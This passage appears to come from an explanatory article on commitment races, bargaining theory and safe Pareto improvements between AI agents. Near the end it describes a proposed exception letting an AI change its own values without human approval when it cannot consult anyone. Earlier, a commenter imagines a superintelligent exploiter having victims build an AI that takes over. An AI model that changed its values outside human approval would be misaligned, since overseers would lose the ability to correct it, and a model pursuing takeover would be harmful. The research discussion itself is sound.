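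The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case like this in 1984. Two people share an island, and each can tell what the other is disposed to do. One has made himself unable to back down from his threats and has a bomb that could destroy the island, so he forces the other to work for him. The victim ends his slavery by making himself unable to give in to threats, which makes threatening him pointless. Then the first man forgets that the victim has changed and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The victim refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational for the victim to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it when doing so meant certain death. Supporters of functional decision theory would dispute that acting on it was irrational.

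Kokotajlo concluded that an agent who cares only about consequences should adopt such a policy only if it expects to meet few counterparts who will harm it whatever its policy. If there are enough such counterparts, every way of resisting exploitation may harm the agent more than it helps.

### Whether to treat a stone like any other demander

Samin considers the most fixed opponent possible, a "stone" with "Threat" written on it, by which he means a player whose behaviour is predetermined and whose payoffs are known. He advises refusing it exactly as often as you would refuse anyone else. He says people will throw far fewer such stones at you if you respond to what your opponents do and ignore what is going on inside them.

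Whether the fair-demand rule benefits you against counterparts that cannot adapt depends on how many of their makers would respond to it. Suppose each counterpart demands 6 dollars out of 10. Some have makers who would have set the demand at 5 if they had expected you to refuse unfair demands at random, and the rest will demand 6 whatever you do. If you accept every demand, you get 4 dollars each time. Under the rule, you refuse one in six of the demands for 6 dollars, so you get an average of 3.33 dollars from the counterparts that still make them, and 5 dollars from those whose makers respond. You lose 67 cents on each of the former and gain a dollar on each of the latter, so you gain on average if more than 40 per cent of the counterparts have makers who would respond.

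The same calculation gives these minimum shares for other cases. The last row uses Samin's version of Chicken, in which a crash is worth −100 and a coin toss is worth 2 to each driver:

| What the stone demands | Refusing at random pays if the share of responsive makers is above | Always refusing pays if the share is above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 dollars out of 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 9 dollars out of 10 | 10% | 20% |
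| That you swerve | About 50% | 97% |

Samin's advice therefore works well against very greedy stones and stones that are usually somebody's trick, but badly if most stones come from makers who committed themselves without considering how you would respond.

These makers may be hard to tell apart, and some have a reason to disguise themselves. A commenter on Samin's post observed that a company can send out customer service staff who have no authority to discuss terms. If you give way to people who cannot negotiate, you will meet more of them. A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that when you refuse a stone, the refusal is aimed at the earlier decision to make it. If most of the stones in circulation had greedy makers who had hidden their role, everyone would learn to suspect stones, and the disguise would stop working.

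### How sure a rigid demander must be

In Samin's version of Chicken, whether it makes sense to commit to driving straight, whatever the other driver's policy, depends on the chance q that the other driver will swerve. Driving straight is worth 5q − 100(1 − q) on average, and swerving is worth −(1 − q), since a driver loses 1 by swerving alone. Driving straight is therefore better only if q is above 99/104, or about 95.2 per cent.

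If a crash is worth −K instead of −100, the condition becomes

q > (K − 1) / (K + 4).

For a driver who values a crash at −2, the threshold is one in six, so it can sensibly commit to driving straight even if it expects most others to do the same.

These figures compare driving straight with simply swerving. A driver might instead propose a coin toss and swerve only if the other refuses. If everyone who would swerve would also accept the coin toss, this is worth 2q − (1 − q), and the threshold rises to (K − 1)/(K + 2):

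| Value of a crash to the driver | Chance of yielding needed, compared with swerving | Chance of yielding needed, compared with proposing a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| −10 | 64.3% | 75.0% |
| −100 | 95.2% | 97.1% |
| −1,000 | 99.5% | 99.7% |

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* notes that either extreme preferences or extreme beliefs can make the risk of conflict seem worthwhile in advance. Agents who have a lot to lose must be almost certain that the other side will yield before they take that risk. For example, suppose a driver would gain 5 if the other driver swerved and lose 100 in a crash. If she is 96 per cent sure that the other will swerve, she expects to gain 0.80 by driving straight. If the true chance is 90 per cent, she loses 5.50 on average.

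A fair-demand agent loses the most when deterring opponents who have little to lose from a conflict, and these are also the opponents most tempted to ignore its policy. To keep a driver who values a crash at −2 from gaining by driving straight, the agent can swerve at most four times in seven. If the agent itself loses 100 in a crash, its expected payoff from doing this is about −43, compared with about −4 when its opponent has just as much to lose.

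### Reasons to expect few rigid demanders

DiGiovanni thinks rigid commitments will probably be rare. He suspects that an agent would make one only if it had little to lose by human standards, although he notes that nobody knows what badly designed AIs might prefer. The thresholds above support this view if a conflict would badly harm both sides.

Kokotajlo also argues that bullying is attractive to an agent that expects to meet mostly cowards. An agent that expects many of the others to have defences against exploitation has less reason to bully, because doing so would waste resources, start fights, and perhaps lead the others to unite against it. Evolution and experience give real agents such defences, and Kokotajlo thinks that an agent without any would want to acquire some once it understood commitment races.

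He also pointed out that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. Dai found this less reassuring because people give in even to empty threats, and AIs that learn from people may be no better. He added that human exploiters have to keep their victims alive, working and reasonably content, whereas a superintelligent exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and let that AI take over. Kokotajlo agreed that AIs that defer to humans on these questions would handle them about as well as humans do, and said that this accounted for much of his worry.

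Other participants saw limits to the problem. One argued that an agent that can really bind itself should hesitate to do so, because it gives up the chance to use anything it learns later. Another pointed out that a threatener can extract at most as much as the harm it can do, so threats matter mainly between agents of similar power, or where destroying is much easier than creating. Kokotajlo accepted that raw power may matter more than bargaining skill, but thought agents would still feel pressure to commit too early.

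Together, these are good reasons to expect rigid demanders to be a minority, but weaker reasons to expect as few of them as the policy requires. In the population model described earlier, if fair-demand agents refuse strictly, about one rigid agent in 2,000 is enough to produce one clash per thousand meetings.

### Looking before committing

If a clash would be so costly, an agent might try to find out what the other side has done before it commits itself. DiGiovanni's 2026 model of AI bargaining includes this choice. Two agents, Alice and Bob, want the same resource. They begin bargaining at a time T, which is the first moment when each knows the single program that the other has committed to. Before T, each can do any of the following:

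- Commit to a program, or to a limit on the programs it may use later, such as never accepting less than half.
- Open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments, such as a server that both trust.
- Prepare, by thinking about strategy or by developing better ways to bind itself.

After T, each program outputs a demand and what its agent will do if the demands are incompatible, such as leaving the resource alone or fighting over it. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's will eventually accept this, and otherwise fight for at least half. Only two agents meet at a time, so the model leaves out reputation. The agents need not commit at the same moment, maximise expected payoffs, or have accurate beliefs about each other.

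Bob could avoid a clash by looking at Alice's program before he chooses his own. But DiGiovanni argues that this gives Alice an incentive to write a program that demands more if Bob has looked, because a look probably means he intends to adapt to what he finds.

In a made-up example, Alice and Bob are dividing 10 dollars. Alice thinks that 90 per cent of agents who look will settle for 3 dollars, and 20 per cent of those who do not. If she demands 7, she expects to get 6.30 from an agent who has looked and 1.40 from one who has not. Her best program therefore demands 7 if Bob has looked and 5 if he hasn't. If she cannot write a program with this condition, she can monitor the server and commit to a high demand as soon as Bob uses it.

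Bob gets 3 dollars if he looks. If he commits to 5 without looking, he gets 5 if Alice has asked for 5 and nothing if she has asked for more. He does better by not looking if he is more than 60 per cent sure that she will ask for 5. If failing to agree would cost him 100 dollars, he would need to be about 98 per cent sure. Some agents will therefore take the gamble of not looking, depending on what they believe and how much they fear conflict.

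An agent may also protect itself by refusing to receive news of its counterpart's commitments. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet prove that she is committed to it. Bob may try to commit to a high demand in the meantime, but he gains from this only if it influences her. If she blocks news of his commitments, he has no reason to make them. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky, because Bob may also block news of hers.

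A commenter on Kokotajlo's post proposed a similar defence in Chicken. If you wear a blindfold, the other driver gains nothing by throwing away the steering wheel. But if both drivers wear blindfolds, they are playing simultaneous Chicken again. The commenter suggested adding a scanner that beeps if the other car swerves. Kokotajlo replied that a driver with a blindfold and a scanner would lose to a driver with only a blindfold, so the race could continue.

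### Giving way only when demands clash

Bob might instead commit without looking, but to a program that gives way if necessary. It first asks for 5 dollars, then accepts 3 if Alice's program will not leave that much. DiGiovanni shows that this causes the same problem. Alice can write a program that checks whether Bob's would give way after a clash, and that demands 7 if so. Bob may then prefer a program that never gives way.

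If Bob's program concedes less, Alice's has less room to raise its demand. For example, if Bob's program will accept no less than 4.50, Alice's can get 5.50. Bob would then do better with a program that never concedes only if he were more than 90 per cent sure that Alice would respond to it by asking for 5.

Bob cannot solve this problem by choosing his concessions better. If his program reaches agreement whatever Alice demands, and none of the money is wasted, she gets whatever she demands and so has an incentive to demand more. The fair-demand rule avoids rewarding higher demands only because it sometimes refuses them. According to DiGiovanni, renegotiation programs avoid this failure because a counterpart that responds to such a program by demanding more loses the chance to renegotiate.

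DiGiovanni argues that neither looking first nor giving way can guarantee agreement, because either may make the other side bargain harder. None of this shows that conflict is inevitable or that rational agents must risk it, and he rejects both claims.

### Why the two sides may not reach an equilibrium

Game theorists usually predict that rational players will end up in a Nash equilibrium, where each side's program is the best response to the other's. The agents could expect to reach one only if they had fairly accurate beliefs about each other. DiGiovanni doubts that they will, partly because they have an incentive to avoid finding out. If Bob looks at Alice's program, he can choose his best response, but he gets only 3 dollars in the resulting equilibrium. DiGiovanni knows of no standard argument for expecting equilibrium that accounts for this incentive.

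One objection is that rational agents will learn to predict each other. Formal results support this, such as Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). DiGiovanni again answers that an agent's record in earlier bargains is a poor guide to what it will do in the current one.

Another objection is that people seem to behave as equilibrium models predict. DiGiovanni says that people routinely depart from these predictions, even when they have far fewer strategies to choose from than AIs would. Participants in the Osaka experiment also departed from them.

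Economists have a version of equilibrium for players who are uncertain about each other's private information. DiGiovanni considers it an improvement, but still not enough. It assumes that each player knows what the other would do with any given information, which players in a commitment race do not know.

He would therefore model each agent as an individual making a decision under uncertainty, and ask what it could plausibly believe about the others. He quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who wrote in 1996 that other agents' acts are "just facts about an uncertain world". On this approach, we need to know why Bob expects refusing an offer to turn out well, even if we already know that he does not want to be exploited or that he reasons as if he moves first. Likewise, the fact that the fair-demand policy does not reward greed is a reason to adopt it only if somebody is likely to respond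 to the lack of reward.

### Making fairness the best response

A participant in the discussion of Soto's post on updatelessness thought that agents could remove the incentive for commitment races by treating their choice of decision theory as a strategic move. If Alice chooses a theory that always tells her to swerve once she learns that Bob won't, Bob's best response is a theory that never swerves, and he will make sure she knows it. She should instead choose one that gives him the most when he does what she thinks is fair. Her program would work as follows:

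1. It tries to agree with Bob's program on the best joint plan, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves.
2. If this fails, it limits Bob's expected payoff to what he would have received under the plan that Alice thinks is fair, less a small penalty.
3. Within that limit, it gets as much as it can for Alice.

If Alice and Bob both use such programs and have compatible ideas of fairness, each program is a best response to the other. Alice can also learn anything about Bob without being disadvantaged, because finding out that he will not swerve does not force her to swerve.

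This generalises the fair-demand policy and faces the same objection, since Bob's program could punish Alice for her idea of fairness. Soto accepted that many practical improvements are possible because we know something about how real agents think, but he doubted that any design would work for all starting beliefs.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post proposed conditional commitments instead. An agent could bind itself to a policy "unless I find an agent with commitment X", so it would never learn about an important commitment too late. Kokotajlo answered that choosing the exceptions is difficult. While listing them, an agent may realise that some opponents will threaten it whatever it does. If it then makes an exception for those opponents, it has given in to them.

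### A solution that its author withdrew

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* began as a confident answer to Kokotajlo. It discusses agents, such as artificial superintelligences (ASIs), that learn about each other by running detailed simulations. It originally argued that these agents don't need to hurry, because each only has to commit before it reads the other's commitment, and it can usually delay reading for as long as it wants. Both can therefore think carefully and commit to a fair demand before reading the other's.

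The two sides might still misjudge each other slightly, so the post included a rule for small overlaps between their claims. Suppose each side claims 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, and then a further half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent. The further punishment is meant to discourage gambling. Without it, an agent could claim 70 per cent at no risk, since it would get 70 from a partner who asked for only 30, and 49 from a partner who asked for 51. With it, if both sides follow the rule, an agent that claims 70 per cent against a partner who claims 51 ends up with 28, and its partner with 9.

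The rule limits the damage only if the overlap is small. When both sides make the same claim, they destroy three times the amount by which their claims overlap. If both claim 51 per cent of the pie, they lose 6 per cent of it. If both claim 60 per cent, they lose 60 per cent, and if both claim two-thirds, they lose all of it.

On 13 April 2025, the author added a note giving the solution a 75 per cent chance of working. The remaining doubt was whether an agent could think about what to commit to without accidentally imagining the other side so accurately that the other side could influence it. Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw.

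The flaw concerns "rocks with ultimatums", agents that have irrevocably committed to a high demand. A careful agent could add an exception to its own commitment and yield to any rock that committed before realising that the exception would exist. The agent does better by yielding to these rocks, and this does not encourage anyone to become one, because the exception excludes anyone it influenced. But if all careful agents add this exception, the agents that do best are those that commit to high demands without first thinking about how others will respond. This restores the pressure to commit early that the argument was meant to remove.

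The same exception would apply to stones that arrive regardless of the agent's policy. A fair-demand agent that could recognise them would have an incentive to yield, because it would get 4 dollars from each stone that demanded 6, instead of 3.33 on average.

The author still thought that the rule for overlaps might stop small disagreements from becoming disasters. A commenter suggested that refusals can influence even agents too simple to simulate the refuser. The author at first thought this was impossible but later decided it might be true. A complex mind may make its decisions using simple reasoning that a much simpler mind could anticipate.

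### What economists have learned from models of commitment

Economists studied this kind of contest long before anyone applied it to AI. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) traces the idea to Thomas Schelling, who in 1956 described bargaining mainly through examples. In 1982, Vincent Crawford summarised Schelling's view as a struggle in which each side tries to convince the other that it cannot retreat from a favourable position, and developed the theory for a single round of bargaining.

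Attempts to commit can fail, which can make them more tempting. Suppose two players are dividing 10 dollars, and each may try to commit to demanding 8. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the other. If only one player succeeds, the other accepts 2. If both succeed, they get nothing, and if neither succeeds, they get 5 each.

If both players try to commit, each expects 5(1 − q²). A player who does not try against one who does expects 5 − 3q, so trying is better whenever q is below 0.6, even if the other player is also trying. When q is 0.5, both will try, and each expects 3.75 instead of the 5 they would expect if neither tried. They also face a one in four chance of getting nothing. When commitments are more reliable, with q above 0.6, the game becomes a form of Chicken, in which each player wants to try only if the other is unlikely to.

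#### A few obstinate bargainers

Players who could back down may also pretend that they can't. Dutta describes Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul's 2000 model of reputation in bargaining as one of the two standard models of bargaining over time. In models of this kind, a few obstinate bargainers can delay agreement even between two reasonable ones, because each may imitate an obstinate one and wait for the other to concede.

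Suppose 1 per cent of bargainers on each side always demand 6 dollars out of 10 and never give in. Everyone else would accept 4 dollars but demands 6 in the hope of passing for obstinate. The money loses value to them at 5 per cent a day. Waiting another day costs a player about 20 cents (5 per cent of the 4 dollars it could have had) but gains it 2 dollars if the other side concedes. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side concedes at a rate of about 10 per cent a day, so that the expected gain from waiting equals the cost. After 46 days, anyone still holding out must be obstinate.

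Two reasonable players wait about five days on average, and delay reduces each player's expected payoff to about 4 dollars. They lose roughly a fifth of the total value, even though only one bargainer in a hundred is obstinate. If only one in a thousand were obstinate, the loss would be about the same, and it would take 69 days to be sure that an opponent was obstinate. The loss would be smaller if some obstinate bargainers demanded only slightly more than half, because reasonable players could imitate them instead.

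A fair-demand agent that insists on 5 dollars is also obstinate in that it never accepts less. It can gain from this if others learn to recognise it, but so can a rigid demander.

#### When backing down is costly

Dutta's own model has no private information and no obstinate types. Two players announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each player can stick to its own or accept what the other leaves. A player that accepts also loses some additional payoff, and this loss grows with the overlap between the demands. If both stick, they try again in the next round, and each values later payoffs less than earlier ones.

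In the simplest version, a player who backs down pays k times the overlap. If both players demand 6 dollars out of 10, their demands overlap by 2, so a player whose k is 1 gets 4 dollars by backing down but pays 2. This payment represents the penalty for retreating in real bargaining. Voters may punish politicians who retreat from a public demand, union officials may lose their jobs, and other bargainers may only lose face.

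Dutta first considers players who know each other well and avoid any plan that both would want to replace. They agree at once. If they are equally patient and have the same costs, the possible splits lie within these ranges:

| Cost of backing down (k) | Smallest possible share | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| 100 | 49.8% | 50.2% |

Equal players who would lose a lot by backing down divide the money almost evenly. This result depends on their being equal, so it does not support the fair-demand policy in general. If one player would lose twice as much as the other by backing down, that player gets about two-thirds. Dutta's results confirm Schelling's insight that weakness can be a strength, because a player who is less able to retreat gets a better deal. Being more patient also improves a player's deal.

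The model also supports a particular standard of fairness. As the costs of backing down rise without limit, the only possible outcome divides the gains in a fixed proportion. For players with equal costs and patience, this is the egalitarian solution. Suppose they are dividing 100 chips, each worth 3 dollars to one player and 1 dollar to the other. The first gets 25 chips and the second gets 75, so both gain 75 dollars. The Nash solution would give them 50 chips each. Models in which players take turns making offers tend to support the Nash solution, so bargainers who learned under different rules might come to see different divisions as normal.

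Strangers can do much worse than players who know each other well. Dutta also examines equilibria in which players' choices depend only on the round and the current demands, and in which they may make incompatible demands for several rounds before they agree. If money loses a tenth of its value each round, two players with a k of 1 can take up to three extra rounds to settle on an even split. With a k of 10, they can take up to 17, by which time the money is worth a sixth of its original value. Stronger commitments narrow the range of possible deals but allow longer and more costly delays.

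If backing down is impossible, the narrow range disappears. The players are then in a repeated Nash demand game, where any efficient split can be an equilibrium, and so can permanent disagreement. For players who know each other well, even a slight ability to back down, with a very large penalty for doing so, restores the single outcome.

Dutta's players know each other's costs and play an equilibrium, and DiGiovanni doubts that AIs will do this. The players' commitments also last only one round. After a failed round, a player can lower its demand without penalty, much as Canada did in talks with the United States over Arctic waters between 1985 and 1988. A public claim to sovereignty had left the Canadian negotiators little room for compromise, but in a later round they avoided the subject and settled for less. An AI that had permanently altered its own code to insist on a demand could not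 lower it later.

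## Limiting the damage when demands still clash

If neither side will lower its demand, the two sides can still make the clash less destructive. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, proposed safe Pareto improvements for situations like this. They imagine people who delegate a game to representatives whose skill they trust, but who cannot say how likely the representatives are to play one way or another.

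By default, each person tells their representative to play as well as possible. The people could instead agree on new instructions, such as to ignore some moves or to value outcomes differently. The new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if nobody can end up worse off than under the old ones, however the representatives would have played. The proofs assume, among other things, that representatives play two games with the same structure in the same way. But the two sides don't have to agree on a fair division, because they can keep their incompatible demands and change only what happens when those demands clash.

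### Simulating the war

DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either AI can check what the other has done. Suppose the resource is worth 100, each side is equally likely to win a war over it, and the war would destroy 40. The winner would take the remaining 60, so each side expects 30. If they instead simulate the war and honour the result, the winner takes all 100 and each side expects 50.

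Whatever the odds, the loser gets nothing from either a real or a simulated war, and the winner gets 40 more from the simulated one. If A would win 70 per cent of the time, simulating the war raises A's expected payoff from 42 to 70 and B's from 18 to 30. A keeps its military advantage without B having to accept that A deserves more.

The two sides need a simulation they both trust, or an estimate of the odds they both accept, and the loser must hand over the resource. DiGiovanni mentions the historical precedents of single combat and "counting coup", in which Plains warriors won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. He adds that these customs differ in important ways from what AIs might do.

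### Surrogate goals

An agent can also protect what it values by giving opponents something else to threaten. Suppose an AI runs a group of hospitals, and an opponent may threaten to disable them unless the AI pays. The AI builds a successor that also cares about preserving a worthless file. If deleting the file is slightly easier for the opponent than disabling the hospitals, and the successor is just as likely to pay either way, the opponent does better by threatening the file. If the successor refuses to pay, the opponent deletes the file and no patients are harmed. Preserving the file is called a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AIs, credits the idea to Baumann.

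If the AI can change how it responds to threats, it does not need to change its values. If it would give in to a threat against the hospitals 70 per cent of the time, it must give in to an equally credible threat against the file about as often. If it gave in less often, the opponent would go back to threatening the hospitals.

DiGiovanni writes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. If the agent sets its demands first, knowing that opponents will later threaten only the surrogate goal, it has little to lose from a refusal and may ask for too much.

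### Renegotiation programs

A renegotiation program follows an agent's ordinary bargaining rule but gives both sides a second chance if their rules clash. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe a simple version:

1. The program checks whether the other side's program also renegotiates. If it does not, the program follows its ordinary rule.
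2. If both programs renegotiate, each works out what would happen if both sides followed their ordinary rules.
3. If this would be wasteful, each program proposes an outcome that is at least as good for both sides.
4. If the proposals match, both programs carry them out. Otherwise they do what their ordinary rules would have done.

In the researchers' example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting does not take place and both people get 0. Each assistant may insist on its own person's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield to a firm demand. With renegotiation programs, they can switch to the third slot when they clash. Each person then gets only 1, the same as if their own assistant had yielded,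 so neither assistant gains by provoking a clash.

The two sides might propose different improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the selection problem. For example, A might accept only a lottery that gives it a 70 per cent chance of winning the territory while B insists on an even chance, which leaves them bargaining over how to settle their first dispute.

DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce this problem by letting each program propose a set of outcomes. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. The agents must use the same rule, but they have no reason to fight over which one, because they can adjust their sets to get the same result under any rule.

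Let m be an agent's payoff from its least favourite Pareto-efficient outcome, which is usually what it gets by conceding everything. Suppose A and B would otherwise end up with payoffs a and b. A adds to its set every outcome that gives B exactly the larger of b and B's m, and gives A at least the larger of a and A's m. B does the same with the roles reversed. Both sets now contain the outcome that gives each agent the larger of its original payoff and its own m.

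A's additions never give B more than B would have got anyway or by conceding completely, so B has no reason to hold out for them. If A offered more, B might refuse the outcomes A likes best to get it. A must also let its set depend on B's. If A always included the fallback, the shared rule might choose the fallback when A would otherwise have got something better.

### How much the guarantee is worth

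The main result of DiGiovanni and colleagues is that, under their assumptions, an agent never expects to lose by adding these outcomes. If every agent adds them whenever doing so costs nothing, no agent does worse than it would have done by fully conceding. In some of the disputes described so far, this would prevent a disaster, while in others it would change nothing:

| Dispute | Each side's payoff from a clash | Each side's guaranteed payoff |
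|---|---|---|
| Samin's version of Chicken | −100 | −1 |
| The two assistants' meeting | 0 | 1 |
| Dividing 10 dollars | 0 | 0 |
| The war over 100 | 30 | 30 |

The guarantee helps only if conflict is worse than complete surrender. In the war over 100, each side expects 30 from fighting and nothing from surrendering the whole resource, so the guarantee does not ensure any improvement. Simulating the war would give each side 50, but the agents might insist on different ways of settling the dispute.

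*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, an explanation of the result by Macé and colleagues, gives mutually assured destruction as a case where the guarantee would matter. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, the guarantee ensures that they avoid annihilation. Yudkowsky's procedure for making concessions provides the same minimum if everyone uses it, but he did not show that each agent would choose to use it.

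DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that no higher minimum can be guaranteed for all the beliefs they allow. Suppose the agents renegotiate over many rounds, and each expects the other to concede nearly everything by the end. Both then make only tiny concessions, so they finish barely above the minimum even though every round improves on the previous outcome.

### What the agents must know and believe

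The result depends on several conditions:

- **Independent choices.** The agents choose their programs simultaneously. Each either thinks its choice says almost nothing about the other's or ignores what it says. DiGiovanni reports that unpublished work suggests the main argument may survive without simultaneous choice, but he wants to check this more carefully.
- **Verifiable behaviour.** Each agent can read the other's program and work out how it would have responded to a different one.
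- **Known payoffs.** Each agent knows what every outcome is worth to the other. Macé and colleagues expect that agents with private information could meet this condition by committing to disclose it if the other side does certain things.
- **No punishment.** Each agent believes that others will not bargain harder against it because it is willing to renegotiate.

Agents that make fair demands because they expect similar reasoners to do the same would not satisfy the first condition, since they treat their own choice as evidence about the other agent's. The proof therefore does not cover them, although they might still benefit from renegotiating.

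Some improvements may need less verification. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that an observer can check afterwards from the players' actions. One example is disarmament, a promise never to take certain actions. It is easier to see whether someone has used a weapon than to work out what they would have demanded in other circumstances.

The condition about punishment is less secure than it first seemed. It rests on the argument that a counterpart loses the chance to renegotiate if it demands more. Macé and colleagues originally called their assumptions about beliefs mild, but *Update for readers*, a July 2026 revision of their explanation, calls them "arguably strong".

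The revision also acknowledges an objection from Lukas Finnveden. As the 2024 paper defines the programs, an agent offers its fallback to any counterpart that uses the same general kind of program, even one that has become more aggressive in renegotiation. Such a counterpart has little to lose by proposing only outcomes that suit itself. The suggested repair is to withdraw the fallback from anyone who responds this way, which the revision describes as promising but not certain to work.

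### When conflict becomes cheap

Like Friendly, agents may ask for more once they know a clash will harm them less. Suppose A can demand 50 or 60 in the war over 100. Half of its possible counterparts will settle for 40, and the rest insist on 50. A demand for 50 always succeeds. If a clash would lead to a real war, demanding 60 gets A 45 on average, so A demands 50. If the two sides would simulate the war instead, demanding 60 gets A 55 on average, so A demands 60.

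The counterparts may change their behaviour too. A counterpart that would get 30 from a real war would settle for 40 to avoid it, but has no reason to settle if a simulated war would give it 50. The agents would then clash every time.

The effect is even larger in Samin's version of Chicken. If a clash gives each driver only −1, driving straight is better than swerving whenever there is any chance that the other will swerve, whereas with a real crash that chance must be above 95 per cent. Two drivers with the guarantee who reason this way both get −1, although fear of a real crash might have led them to toss a coin and get 2 each on average. The guarantee therefore limits the worst outcome but can make a mediocre one more likely.

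An agent has what DiGiovanni calls participation independence if it makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart takes part, as Friendly promised Clippy it would. Two agents that choose their programs at the same time automatically meet this condition, because neither can react to the other's choice.

An agent can satisfy participation independence and still raise its demand against everyone. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60 per cent whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would not take part. This violates what he calls foreknowledge independence, which requires an agent to demand what it would have demanded with that knowledge.

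In the example above, this could start a war. Suppose A must set its demand before it knows whether B will take part, and puts the probability that B will at s. Demanding 60 is then worth 45 + 10s on average, so A demands 60 if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to take part. If B stays out and insists on 50, they fight a real war and each expects 30. Had A known that B would stay out, it would have demanded 50 and split the resource evenly with B.

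Some researchers think foreknowledge independence is important, but DiGiovanni is unsure whether agents need it before others will agree to take part. With foreknowledge independence, the option of a safe improvement cannot increase the risk of conflict with those who refuse the improvement.

### Reasons to stay out

Some agents may still opt out, as Clippy did because it expected Friendly to back down. An agent that opts out might also demand more from any agent that uses a safe improvement, without checking whether that agent would offer it a fallback. DiGiovanni notes that an agent might rely on such a crude signal because it fears that studying its counterpart closely would make it easier to exploit. Threatening to withdraw the fallback would not deter this agent, since it never planned to use one.

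Agents that commit blindly to protect their bargaining position might ignore offers of a safe improvement for the same reason, though DiGiovanni does not find this argument persuasive on its own. Even if learning the other side's demands would weaken an agent's position, learning about an offer to limit the damage might not.

Oesterheld raised a more basic difficulty, which DiGiovanni calls the "justification gap". Showing that new instructions are better than the default does not show that they are better than every alternative. A might agree that a simulated war is better than a real one and still prefer a third plan, such as demanding 70 and refusing to simulate anything. The 2024 result is meant to close this gap by covering any bargaining program an agent might have used, but it relies on the assumptions about beliefs described above.

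### Compared with fair demands

A fair-demand policy tries to stop agents from making unfair demands, while a safe Pareto improvement limits the damage when they make them anyway. They need different things from the other side:

| | Fair-demand policy | Safe Pareto improvement |
|---|---|---|
| **What others must do** | Adapt to the policy, or follow it with a compatible idea of fairness | Accept a compatible improvement and not demand more because of it |
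| **Result against a rigid demander that accepts the improvement** | A full-cost clash whenever the agent refuses | A less costly clash |
| **Result against a rigid demander that rejects it** | A full-cost clash whenever the agent refuses | No change from the agent's ordinary rule |

A rigid demander can accept an improvement without lowering its demand, as long as it has left open what it will do after a refusal. This may be easier to obtain than a concession, because the demander gives up nothing it expected to win.

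DiGiovanni gives an example that combines the two approaches. Two agents are negotiating over the values of a superintelligent successor. One demands a 50 per cent share whatever happens. The other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, both keep their demands. If the demands clash, the agents still fight for control, and one may lose everything, but neither uses a doomsday device.

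Safe improvements would also allow for more rigid demanders. Suppose all the fair-demand agents and nine in ten rigid demanders in the earlier population model accepted a safe improvement. With strict refusal, the population could contain about one rigid agent in 200, instead of one in 2,000, before fully damaging clashes reached one per thousand meetings. This assumes that less damaging clashes do not lead more agents to become rigid.

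Combining a fair-demand policy with the fallback is simplest if the agent always refuses unfair demands. In Samin's version of Chicken, a driver who never yields to a committed opponent gets −100 without the fallback, while both drivers get −1 with it. The opponent could have had 2 from a coin toss, so it still does worse by committing to drive straight against this driver. Refusing also leaves the driver no worse off than swerving would.

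Random refusal is harder to combine with a fallback. A driver who swerves 97 per cent of the time relies on a small chance of a terrible crash to deter its opponent. If the fallback reduces the opponent's loss from a clash to 1, driving straight gives the opponent 4.82 on average instead of 1.85, well above the 2 it would get from a coin toss. To restore the deterrent, the driver must swerve less than half the time, since driving straight and the coin toss are worth the same to the opponent when the driver swerves with probability (2 + 1)/(5 + 1) = 1/2.

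The driver loses nothing by refusing more often, since it gets −1 either way. But it now bargains harder because its opponent has taken part, which violates participation independence. On some rolls of the die, the opponent gets −1 where it would have got 5 by staying out. The change is no longer safe for the opponent, even though its average payoff remains close to 2.

### The 2026 research agenda

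The Center on Long-Term Risk published DiGiovanni's agenda in April 2026. He expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but not with overwhelming likelihood. He mainly worries that early AIs or their developers will rule out these improvements by mistake.

For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had wiped out humanity, the AI could not get approval to adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone, and thinks this would add very little risk. Developers may still be reluctant, because the AI itself would have to judge whether the exception applied.

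The agenda proposes testing whether language models make commitments that rule out safe improvements, fail to suggest them where they would clearly help, or reason badly about them. The tests would start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents, including agents that delegate to others. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and is unsure how well findings about today's models will apply to future ones. The Center also warns that trying to correct such failures could backfire, for instance by making AIs delay commitments that would have supported a safe improvement.

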